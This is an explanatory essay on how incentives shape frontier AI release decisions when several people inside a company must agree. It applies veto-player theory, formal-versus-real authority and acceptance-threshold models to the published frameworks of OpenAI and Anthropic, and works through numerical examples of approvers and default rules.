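# Which incentives change frontier AI release decisions when several parties must agree

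## Release decisions and the people who take part in them

A release decision is an artificial intelligence (AI) company's choice to release a model widely, release it to selected users, delay it or shelve it. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build at great expense. A company often needs several people to agree before it releases such a model, and those responsible for sales want somewhat different things from those responsible for safety. An incentive, such as a bonus, a fine or the fear of a rival's launch, changes the decision only if it persuades the person whose agreement is missing, or changes who that person is, what the others propose, or what happens if they fail to agree.

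### What a company can decide

In a wide release, any customer who accepts the company's terms can use the model, usually through an app or a paid connection to their own software. A restricted release goes only to selected users or withholds some capabilities. For example, a company might give security firms a version that will probe computer networks and give the public one that won't. A delay postpones release until a set date or until the model meets some condition. A shelved model has no release date. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns its own researchers voiced, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

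A company can also keep a model for its own staff, who may use it to write code or help build the next model. Outsiders don't see this use, and refusing to release the model does not by itself prevent it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would let regulators block a commercial release and, separately, block training or use inside the company, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

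News reports do not always distinguish between these choices. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, presented this as a pause in release but described a later start to training, in January instead of November according to Mathur. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported both a later start to training and a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Starting training later delays the point at which there is a model to release. A release decision in the strict sense concerns a model that already exists, has cost a great deal of money and may already be in use by staff, so the people who decide face different pressure.

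Amodei added that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The "we" could mean Amodei alone, a group of executives or the board. An outsider has to find out which to know what would lengthen or shorten the delay.

### The usual parties

Titles vary by company, but the duties are fairly constant. The chief executive answers to the board for the whole company, including its revenue, reputation and survival. A commercial or product lead is responsible for sales, customer satisfaction and launching on time. A safety lead is responsible for finding out what the model can do, how it might cause harm and whether the safeguards are good enough. Security staff protect the company's systems and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned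 in training. Anyone who stole the weights could use them to run a copy of the model. Legal staff are responsible for legal compliance and the company's exposure to lawsuits. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it answers to shareholders and, in some companies, for a stated public mission.

Researchers and engineers below this level rarely have a formal say over a release, but they can create problems for a company whose decision they oppose. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributes such successes partly to bargaining power, which he takes to be the ability to harm the other side if it doesn't agree, while withstanding the harm to oneself.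 AI specialists had a lot of bargaining power because demand for them exceeded supply. Google's announcement followed the letter, but this doesn't prove that the letter was decisive. Belfield's cases also date from 2013 to 2019, so they don't establish how much bargaining power AI specialists have today.

People's duties don't fully describe what they want. A safety lead usually joined the company because she thinks its products can do good, which they can do only if people use them. If she always refuses, colleagues will also stop asking her. The commercial lead has good reason to fear a disaster, because he would lose customers and perhaps his job. Chief executives are open about their mixed aims. In the essay that announced the delay, which KTVU quotes, Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued in the same passage for going more slowly. People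 also change roles. Nolan reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security.

Financial incentives do not always favour an early launch. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News, yet Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after his announcement. One morning's trading cannot show that investors liked the delay itself, but it is a reason not to assume that a commercial lead must oppose every postponement.

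The two leads therefore differ mostly in degree and in what they would be blamed for. People will ask the commercial lead to explain a delayed launch that loses customers to a rival, and the safety lead to explain a released model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Even if the two share the same general hopes for the company, they can read the same test results and want different things done.

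### Approval, advice and veto

An ordinary property sale has most of the elements of a release decision. Suppose Anna and Ben have inherited a house in equal shares. Anna wants to sell it, but Ben lives there and does not want to sell. A buyer has made an offer, a surveyor has reported on the roof, and the law requires both owners to sign.

| Term | Meaning in a release decision | In the sale of the house |
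|---|---|---|
| Approver | A person or body whose agreement the company's procedure requires before release | Anna and Ben |
| Advice | An opinion that the approvers may hear and then ignore | The surveyor's report |
| Veto | The power to prevent a release by refusing agreement | Either owner's power to withhold a signature |
| Override | A higher authority's power to release despite an approver's refusal | A court's power to order the sale |
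| Fallback | What happens if the parties do not agree | They keep the house, and Ben goes on living in it |
| Default rule | The rule that says whether silence or disagreement leads to release or to no release | Without two signatures there is no sale |
| Pivotal party | The party whose change of mind would change the decision, given what the others want | Ben |

A lower fee from the estate agent would change nothing for Anna, because she already wants to sell. Letting Ben stay for another year might get his signature, and a court order would make it unnecessary. If Anna also came to prefer keeping the house, neither of them would be pivotal alone, because winning over one would still leave the other's refusal. Ben might also sign while telling everyone that he thinks the sale is a mistake. An approver in a company does the same by standing aside, which means letting a proposal pass without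 supporting it.

When a company says its safety team "reviews" every model, the team may have a veto or may only give advice. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who inside an AI company can stop a model's training or use, and they don't count people who can only recommend stopping, request a delay or publish concerns. Their model of a real veto is the rocket launch, where a controller asks each station whether it is ready and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the ground, without the engineer having to win an argument first. They argue that in the AI industry the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with nothing to connect them. A news report may not show whether researchers had a veto. In the GPT-6.1 Astra case, researchers voiced concerns and OpenAI halted the rollout, but KTVU's account leaves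 open whether any of them could have halted it or whether they persuaded someone who could.

Some vetoes can be overridden. In Japan's legislature, for example, the lower house can overrule the upper by a two-thirds majority. Such a veto is weaker than a final one because the party that used it can end up with an outcome it likes less than no change. But it still forces the other side to assemble the larger majority or, in a company, to take the matter to a chief executive or board, who must then take responsibility for the decision.

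### Why a company counts as several deciders

People inside an AI company have to agree on a release, but economic models of competition between AI companies usually leave this out. They treat each company as one player who chooses how fast to go or how much to spend on safety, much as people do when they say "OpenAI decided". This simplification suits questions about rivalry, but it can give the wrong answer about incentives. In such a model, a large enough fine for harmful releases makes the company more careful. But if two people must approve a release and the fine comes out of the budget of the one who already wanted to wait, the decision doesn't change.

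In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March objected to treating a firm as a single mind. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote, as quoted by Gibbons (2019) in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*. They thought conflict inside organisations mostly stays unresolved, so a theory of the firm should not start by assuming one consistent goal. They described the firm as a coalition of people who work together on terms they have bargained over. March had earlier called the executive a political broker, who cannot end the conflict by paying everyone off and getting them to agree on a higher goal.

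On this account, side payments hold the coalition together. Cyert and March used the term broadly, to cover money, authority, personal treatment and, most important to them, commitments about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. A safety lead who agrees to a launch in return for a promise of more testing staff, or of a stricter rule next time, has received the same sort of side payment. The promise also changes what the company will do later, so the bargaining helps to set the goals that outsiders then attribute to it.

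Describing a firm as a single decider is close to accurate where a founder can easily replace anyone who refuses an order. Elsewhere, a chief executive who can order a release may still have to consider whether others will obey. Gibbons, an economist at MIT, concedes that most models in his field assume that the boss chooses and the choice is carried out. He contrasts them with the management theorist Chester Barnard's 1938 observation that in good organisations executives do not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. Some newer economic work likewise treats power inside a firm as the result of a contest more than of the organisation chart. Economists also have a theory of teams whose members want the same thing and differ only in what they know. That theory suits some problems but seldom fits disputes over release, because more information does not necessarily bring the two leads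 to agree.

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. Some veto players are established by a constitution, such as the US president and the two houses of Congress, while others arise from the political situation, such as the parties in a governing coalition. The potential for change falls as veto players become more numerous, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each collective player become more united.

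This approach is useful because it looks past labels. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) groups Italy with the United States because both have many veto players, although one is a parliamentary system and the other presidential. Greece and the United Kingdom each have one. Similarly, an AI company with fewer safety bodies can have more veto players. A company with a safety committee, a chief risk officer and an outside council has only one veto player if they all advise a chief executive who decides alone. A company with none of these bodies has more than one if a safety lead must also sign off on every release.

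Tsebelis takes no position on whether having more veto players is good, because veto players preserve whatever is already in place. He argues that several of them together keep deficits high in a country accustomed to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in a country accustomed to low ones, such as Switzerland. The same reasoning applies to AI releases. A safety lead's veto holds back a dangerous model only if the model stays unreleased when the parties fail to agree. If a restricted release is already running and someone proposes to withdraw it, the commercial lead's veto keeps the model in use. Tsebelis notes that "default outcome" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", since failure to agree does not always leave things as they were.

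The comparison with states is limited because a company's vetoes may be easier to remove. Constitutions are hard to amend, and a president cannot dismiss the Senate. But a chief executive or board may be able to quickly rewrite the company's procedure for approving releases, or move the person who holds the veto to another post. Counting a company's deciders therefore starts with who has a veto on paper, but also depends on how secure they are in their jobs.

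### A company with two leads

The smallest case with these features is an imaginary company with one commercial lead and one safety lead. The company has finished training a model, and the commercial lead proposes to release it widely. Both leads are approvers, so the model stays unreleased unless both agree. They can also agree on an alternative, such as a restricted release or a delay for more tests. A chief executive sits above them but does not intervene yet.

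Both leads have seen the same test results and accept the same estimate of the probability that a wide release would lead to serious harm. Each has an acceptance threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which that person still prefers release to the fallback. The safety lead's threshold is above zero, and the commercial lead's is higher but well below 100%. If the estimate is below both thresholds, they release the model, and if it is above both, neither wants to. They disagree only when the estimate is between the two thresholds.

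## How to establish whose agreement is required

The example stipulates that both leads at the imaginary company are approvers, but an outsider has to work out who the approvers are at a real company, usually from its safety framework. This is the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they require and who decides. Frameworks deal mostly with testing, so the rules on who decides are easy to miss. In OpenAI's 21-page framework, they take up one page.

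### Five questions to ask of a procedure

1. Who proposes the release? The proposer chooses what the others react to. A safety lead who would refuse a wide release might accept a restricted one, but only if somebody puts it forward.
2. Who must consent? These people are the approvers. Some may work outside the company, as on the joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up.
3. Who only advises?
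4. Who can override a refusal, or reverse an approval?
5. Who appoints and removes each of these people? If the commercial lead can dismiss the safety lead, her veto lasts only as long as he puts up with it.

The second and third questions can usually be answered from the verbs in a framework. People who "approve", "decide" or "determine" have power over the outcome, while people who "review", "recommend" or "receive" may have none. Passive sentences can leave out the person who acts. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use". The sentence does not name the approver, and OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its older framework for details of who governs a release.

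An outsider also has to check that the procedure covers the release. That older framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, applies to every frontier model the company plans to release and to significant changes in how people can use an existing one, such as letting customers train it further. It applies to smaller updates only if they make the model unexpectedly more capable by a large margin. A commercial lead who can present a new model as a small update may therefore need nobody's agreement under the framework. In unclear cases, a group of safety staff decides whether the framework applies, which gives that group some power before anyone discusses the release.

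### OpenAI's procedure

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* seems to still be in force, since it is the latest that OpenAI is known to have published. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the higher of its two danger levels. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, and on 1 September it announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. But when OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release under "our Preparedness Framework" in *Path to Astra* (2026), it mentioned no new version, and the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 don't include one. A revision could have appeared outside those weeks, and OpenAI may have changed its internal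 practice without publishing anything.

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document did not replace the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Under the 2025 text, staff run automated tests on a model before release and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The group decides either that it needs more evidence or whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether these reduce the risk enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests,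 or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

All of these recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can decide without the group's participation because, OpenAI says, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

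The table applies the five questions to a release and to changes in each framework. "No rule" means the provisions on decision-making or on updates do not settle the matter.

| Question | Release of a covered model | Change to the *Preparedness Framework* | Change to the *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | No rule | No rule | The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership, or any of five senior staff, including the general counsel |
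| Who must consent? | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive or a designee | No explicit rule; the legal department runs the process and determines which updates the company needs |
| Who only advises? | The Safety Advisory Group | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff who work with the legal department |
| Who can override or reverse? | The board | The board | No rule; two boards receive important changes "for oversight" |
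| Who appoints and removes? | Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair; no rule on early removal | The same | No rule |

On paper, then, OpenAI has one approver. The Safety Advisory Group has no veto, so it belongs in the row for advisers. Leadership appoints its members to one-year terms, which may be renewed, and also appoints its chair, a role it expects to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so someone who wanted a different recommendation would have to persuade the chair, not just a majority of the members.

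The lack of a rule on who proposes release plans matters because, if the product team always writes the first plan, the safety staff spend their time responding to a plan for a wide release. They can suggest other conditions, but by then the company may have set a launch date and told customers about it.

The board could stop a release that the chief executive had approved or order one that he had refused, but only the second is an override in the sense used here. The board doesn't have to agree beforehand, and if it does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also assigns oversight of the most serious risks, for EU purposes, to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the European Union. It contains no rule on whether those directors could refuse a release there.

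### Anthropic and the other companies

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company used in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model. The officer is a staff member whose job is to see that the company carries out the policy. If they decided to release it, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors.

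So the officer was an approver, while the board and the Trust only had a right to be told about the release beforehand. The answer to the fifth question changes this somewhat. The officer's consent matters less if the chief executive can choose a different officer. The Trust had no say over a particular release, but it helped choose the directors who can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, so anyone analysing one of its releases in December 2026 would have to apply the five questions to the newer text.

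Other companies' published commitments are often clearer about when to stop than about who decides to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, contained conditions for halting a planned release. Eight, not including xAI's, contained conditions for halting development. All twelve had some provision for oversight by people inside or outside the company. Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison may be out of date.

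A company can commit to halting development without saying who has the power to halt it. In a passage that METR reproduces, Meta promised to stop development if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" and the company cannot reduce the risk. The sentence does not say who makes the assessment, although that person has a good deal of power. Microsoft wrote that its capability assessments would inform "decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment", but that passage does not say who decides either. xAI's opening commitment was weaker, since it described procedures that the company "may utilize". To fill in the table for any of these companies, an outsider needs the provisions on accountability and must distinguish a power to refuse from a right to see reports.

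Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish the name of the person who owns the decision, not just of a committee, along with the date the arrangement began, a number that others can check, and a procedure for stopping a release, already used or tested while outsiders watched. OpenAI identifies the owner by office, but the chief executive may delegate the decision to someone who isn't publicly named. Its decision-making rules don't include a count of how often leadership departed from the advisory group's advice, so outsiders know who may decide but have little idea whose opinion usually prevails.

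### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A boss with the right to decide may accept a subordinate's recommendation because only the subordinate has studied the question.

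In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several options and don't know at first which are good. Some options are so bad that an uninformed person does better choosing none than picking at random. Each can make an effort to learn the options' values. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts it provided their interests are similar enough. If neither is informed, they choose none.

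The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If a chief executive has time to understand one release in five, E is 0.2, and if the safety staff understand nine in ten, e is 0.9. The staff then effectively decide 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the cases, even though their formal role is advisory. The chief executive decides 20 per cent, and in the remaining 8 per cent nobody knows enough to act.

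The chief executive gains by accepting this. Let B be the benefit of getting her own favourite option, and α the chance that the subordinate's favourite gives her that same benefit instead of nothing. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

With α at 0.7, this comes to about 0.70B. If she ignored her staff and acted only when informed herself, she would get 0.2B. As α falls, she trusts the staff's aims less, so their advice becomes less useful to her and she has more reason to investigate for herself.

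When the boss investigates more, her subordinate has less reason to, because his findings matter only when she has none of her own. His reward for extra effort is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the probability that she has findings. If she raises E from 0.2 to 0.6, that reward halves, and he will probably do less work. Giving him formal authority would encourage him to learn more, but she would lose control over the cases in which they disagree. Aghion and Tirole also argue that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

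This makes it plausible that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides many releases in practice. The group can request deeper tests and consult independent experts, so it can learn things the chief executive doesn't know. If it finds that a model has crossed no threshold, it can recommend no further action, and a busy chief executive has little reason to reopen the matter. Aghion and Tirole's model fits a major launch less well. It assumes that an uninformed boss would prefer to do nothing, but a chief executive who has promised customers a product already leans towards releasing it. He may accept a favourable recommendation without reading the report but study an unfavourable one closely, looking for a reason to disagree. In that case the advisers have less real authority to stop a release than to let one through. The public evidence doesn't show how much real authority they have at OpenAI.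 In *Path to Astra* the company writes "we believe" that the safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't report what the group recommended or who made the final decision.

The same theory explains how a veto can have little effect. Suppose a safety lead must sign off on every release, but she has no testers of her own and receives only a summary, two days before the release date, from the team that wants to launch. She has formal authority but almost no information. Unless the summary alarms her, she will sign, because her colleagues will ask for a reason if she refuses and she won't have one. Earlier access to the model, a testing budget and the right to bring in outside experts would give her real power, even if the rule about her signature stayed the same. At OpenAI, leadership is responsible for funding the work that the framework requires, so the leaders whom the safety staff advise also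 affect how much those staff can find out.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, including which tests staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor. An approver who joins at the end inherits all of these. They also regard a power to stop a release as unproven if nobody has ever used or tested it. But a low number of refusals doesn't show that a veto is ineffective, because staff may withdraw or change a plan when they expect the safety lead to refuse it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge.

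### Whether the chief executive is the only veto player

OpenAI's rules seem to support an objection to analysing a company as several parties who must agree. If one executive can overrule everyone else, that executive has the only veto. The safety lead and the commercial lead can argue their cases, but the chief executive decides after hearing them. On this view, an incentive matters only if it changes the chief executive's decision, and a model with several vetoes makes the analysis more complicated without improving its predictions.

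The objection is right about many companies and many releases. It is also right that, at OpenAI, only the chief executive must consent before a release. But it assumes that he can overrule people without consequences and that nobody can overrule him.

OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, and the *Preparedness Framework* gives the board's Safety and Security Committee access to the company's processes. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025), OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair the committee and that chief executive Sam Altman was no longer on it. Altman therefore doesn't review his own decisions there. If he expects the board to reverse a release, he has a reason not to approve it, so the board can affect the decision without acting publicly.

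A board may also be unable to use its formal authority. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the right to remove him but could not keep a functioning company without him. Boards also depend on executives for information, and they need to learn of a release early enough to reverse it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo harm already done or recall weights it has published for download. An outsider should count the board as a second veto player only if its members would hear of the release in time and be willing to act against the chief executive.

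OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 produced a stronger constraint. The attorneys general of Delaware and California each allowed the plan to proceed on conditions. Delaware's conditions included authority for the Safety and Security Committee to require further safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It doesn't have to approve each model, but it can block a release. The chief executive cannot remove this power by rewriting the framework, because state officials set the terms that grant it. He therefore does not hold the only formal veto at OpenAI. In practice, much depends on whether the committee would block a launch that the rest of the company wanted.

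A safety lead with no veto can still deter the chief executive from overruling her, because she may resign and explain why in public. He overrules her only if the expected gain from releasing the model now, instead of doing what she asks, is greater than the probability that she resigns or speaks out multiplied by the damage if she does. Suppose that a delay would cost the company $200 million and her public resignation would cost it $1 billion. If he thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she would resign publicly, the expected damage is $250 million and he gives way. If he thinks the chance is 10 per cent, the expected damage is $100 million and he goes ahead with the release.

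She can stop the release in one case but not in the other, even though her job and the rules are the same in both. Her influence also depends on what she asks for. A request for two more weeks of testing, at a cost of perhaps $50 million, would succeed even at the lower probability. Unlike a formal veto, her influence has a limit, because a large enough gain from release would outweigh any resignation.

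OpenAI's rules may discourage the chief executive a little from overruling the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendations, within limits for highly sensitive information. The chief executive therefore cannot count on hiding a decision to overrule the group from employees. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework, but overruling the group is not a breach because the framework allows it.

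Some evidence suggests that company leaders have reason to worry about departures. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work. This is one outsider's opinion, and Axios does not link any of the departures to an overruled recommendation. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon worked on training models, not on approving them. His resignation shows that staff will sometimes leave and speak out, but it doesn't show that fear of this has changed a particular release.

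A resignation is likely to do the most damage when the person is hard to replace, when outsiders know her and when she can explain her objection without breaking a confidentiality agreement. It is likely to do less if several colleagues have already left, because one more departure is less of a surprise, or if she has threatened to resign before and stayed.

The analysis of a company like OpenAI should begin with the chief executive as the only approver, and add another person or body only if ignoring them would have a specific consequence for the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee, for example, could halt the release. A safety lead might respond with a damaging resignation, which the chief executive may or may not be willing to risk. An advisory council whose members would write a critical letter and then carry on as before can be left out, because ignoring it would usually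 have no consequence.

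## How to find the party whose consent decides the outcome

After identifying the approvers, an outsider still has to work out whose decision an incentive would need to change. The imaginary company with two leads is a more useful example than OpenAI, where formally only the chief executive must consent.

### One person's acceptance threshold

Each approver compares what she gets if the company releases the model with what she gets if it doesn't. Release brings her a benefit, B. With probability p it also leads to serious harm, which costs her H. If the company does not release the model, she gets the fallback, F. She counts all of these in points on a scale of her own, which can take in money, reputation, conscience and anything else she cares about. She accepts the release if

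B − pH ≥ F,

which is the same as

p ≤ (B − F) / H.

The expression on the right is her acceptance threshold. It rises when she gains more from release, when harm would hurt her less, or when the fallback gets worse. Multiplying B, H and F by ten doesn't change it, so an outsider can compare two people's thresholds without deciding whether a point means as much to both. Someone who prefers the fallback even to a harmless release has a negative threshold and will always refuse. Someone who would lose his job unless the model launched might have a threshold above 1, in which case he would accept release even if harm were certain.

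This calculation assumes that people with a veto use it to further their own interests, which can include the safety of strangers. Other work on veto players, which Ganghof (2003) reviews, makes the same assumption.

The idea of such a threshold comes from medicine. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their answer as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for a patient who has the disease and the harm is what it does to one who doesn't. The same formula gives the release threshold if "the model is harmless" replaces "the patient has the disease". Compared with the fallback, releasing a harmless model gains B − F, and releasing a harmful one loses H − (B − F).

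Doctors often depart from the threshold the formula gives. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that people do not always maximise expected value, and that the original formula did not explicitly allow for differences in how much people mind the harms of treatment. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the threshold also depends on how ill the patient is, because withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient. The paper adds that researchers have not agreed on the best way to determine the threshold. An outsider will know even less about an executive's threshold, but it is often enough to know which approver's threshold is lowest and whether an incentive would raise it.

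### When everyone must agree

Suppose both leads put the probability of serious harm at 5 per cent, so p is 0.05. For the commercial lead, B is 10, H is 50 and F is −2, because he would have to explain a missed launch. His threshold is 12/50, or 0.24. For the safety lead, B is 2, H is 100 and F is 0, so her threshold is 2/100, or 0.02. The release is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points to him, which is above his fallback of −2. It is worth 2 − 5 = −3 points to her, which is below her fallback of 0. She refuses, so the company does not release the model.

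Doubling the commercial lead's benefit raises his threshold to 0.44 but doesn't change the decision, because he already wanted the release. Raising the safety lead's benefit from 2 to 6 lifts her threshold to 0.06, and the company releases the model. The company could raise her benefit by promising her more testing staff, paid for from the new model's revenue. Lowering her fallback from 0 to −4 also lifts her threshold to 0.06. That could happen if a rival were about to launch something more dangerous, or if her colleagues threatened to shut her out of future decisions. Engineers could also improve the safeguards until p fell to 0.015, which is below her original threshold. Only the better safeguards make the release less dangerous, because the other changes leave the risk at 5 per cent.

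The safety lead agrees to a release she still values at −3 when her fallback is −4. She would probably stand aside rather than speak in its favour. According to *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026), a member of a group that decides by consensus may stand aside even when she would gain from blocking a proposal today, because she would lose more in future cooperation. Her signature on a release therefore doesn't show that she thinks it is safe.

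The same theory implies that when a decision must be unanimous, the member least willing to let a proposal pass sets the limit on what the group can adopt, however many others oppose it. In a company where everyone must agree, the lowest threshold therefore determines which models can be released. If the company also gave a veto to its general counsel, whose threshold is 0.03, it would have three approvers instead of two but would release the same models, provided that all three agreed about p.

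Companies also publish limits on the risk they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question how developers could apply these limits consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Two companies with identical written limits could still release models at different levels of risk if the approvers at one were stricter than the limits required.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), by contrast, treats the laboratory as one player that controls which AI capabilities reach defenders and attackers, and when. Giving defenders early access is the laboratory's best choice across the range of capability estimates the paper considers. In a company with two approvers, early access would still need the consent of the person with the lower threshold.

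### When the company releases by default

If the default rule is reversed, the company releases the model unless both leads agree to stop it. F is still what each lead gets if the model stays unreleased, so their thresholds don't change. At a probability of 0.05, the safety lead wants to stop the release and the commercial lead doesn't, so the company releases the model. The commercial lead is now the pivotal party, and the outcome depends on the highest threshold.

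Suppose that he would lose 300 points instead of 50 if serious harm occurred, perhaps because a new law made him personally liable. His threshold falls to 12/300, or 0.04. He joins the safety lead in refusing, and they stop the release. Under the original rule, the same law would have lowered his threshold just as much without changing the outcome, because she was already refusing.

| Change from the original example | New threshold | Both must agree to release | Both must agree to stop |
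|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No release | Release |
| Commercial lead's B rises from 10 to 20 | His rises to 0.44 | No release | Release |
| Safety lead's B rises from 2 to 6 | Hers rises to 0.06 | Release | Release |
| Safety lead's F falls from 0 to −4 | Hers rises to 0.06 | Release | Release |
| p falls from 0.05 to 0.015 | None | Release | Release |
| Commercial lead's H rises from 50 to 300 | His falls to 0.04 | No release | No release |

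International trade law has changed whose consent decides the outcome of a dispute. Under GATT, the agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel's report took effect only if every member consented, so the losing country could block it (*Introduction: Anatomy of the WTO Impasse*). The WTO adopts a report within 60 days unless a party to the dispute appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it (*Adoption and Implementation of Reports*). Without an appeal, the losing country can now block a report only if the other members, including the winner, agree to reject it.

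The commercial lead's veto over withdrawing a release that is already running works in the same way.

### When only some approvers must agree

Suppose the company adds three more approvers and requires k of the five to agree. The release passes when at least k people have thresholds at or above p, so the k-th highest threshold decides the outcome. This is the lowest threshold if everyone must agree, and the highest if one person's support is enough, as it was under the reversed default.

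In the table, p is again 0.05. "Short by" is the number of points a person would need to move from refusing to accepting. The last column gives the smallest total number of points that would get the release approved, assuming a point is equally hard to provide to anyone. Any incentive can provide these points, including a larger testing budget.

| Approver | B, H, F | Threshold | Short by | Governs if release needs | Lowest total payment |
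|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial lead | 10, 50, −2 | 0.24 | 0 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| Finance chief | 8, 80, 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Head of security | 3, 75, 0 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.75 |
| General counsel | 3, 100, 0 | 0.03 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 2.75 |
| Safety lead | 2, 100, 0 | 0.02 | 3 | 5 of 5 | 5.75 |

If three of the five must agree, the release is one vote short. Each of the three people who refuse is pivotal because any of them could supply that vote, but the head of security is the easiest to persuade. The company can leave the safety lead's objections unanswered, which is the main practical difference between a majority and a unanimous rule. An outsider who assumed that the most worried person always decides would focus on the wrong person.

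Who is pivotal also depends on p. When p is 0.035, the head of security accepts, which gives the release the three votes it needs. She, the finance chief and the commercial lead are all pivotal, because any of them could stop the release by changing sides. When p is 0.025, the general counsel accepts too. The release then has four votes, so nobody is pivotal alone, and an incentive that turned only one approver against it would not stop it.

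### Two refusals at once

If four of the five must agree and p is 0.05, the release needs two more votes. If the company satisfies only the head of security, the release still fails. An observer might conclude that the incentive was useless, although it won one of the two missing votes.

If the company makes each promise conditional on release, it won't pay unless the release happens. It can also use an incentive that affects every approver. Better safeguards that cut p to 0.03 would satisfy both the head of security and the general counsel. A bonus worth 3 points to each approver on release would persuade all five, but it would cost 15 points, while paying only the three who refuse would cost 5.75.

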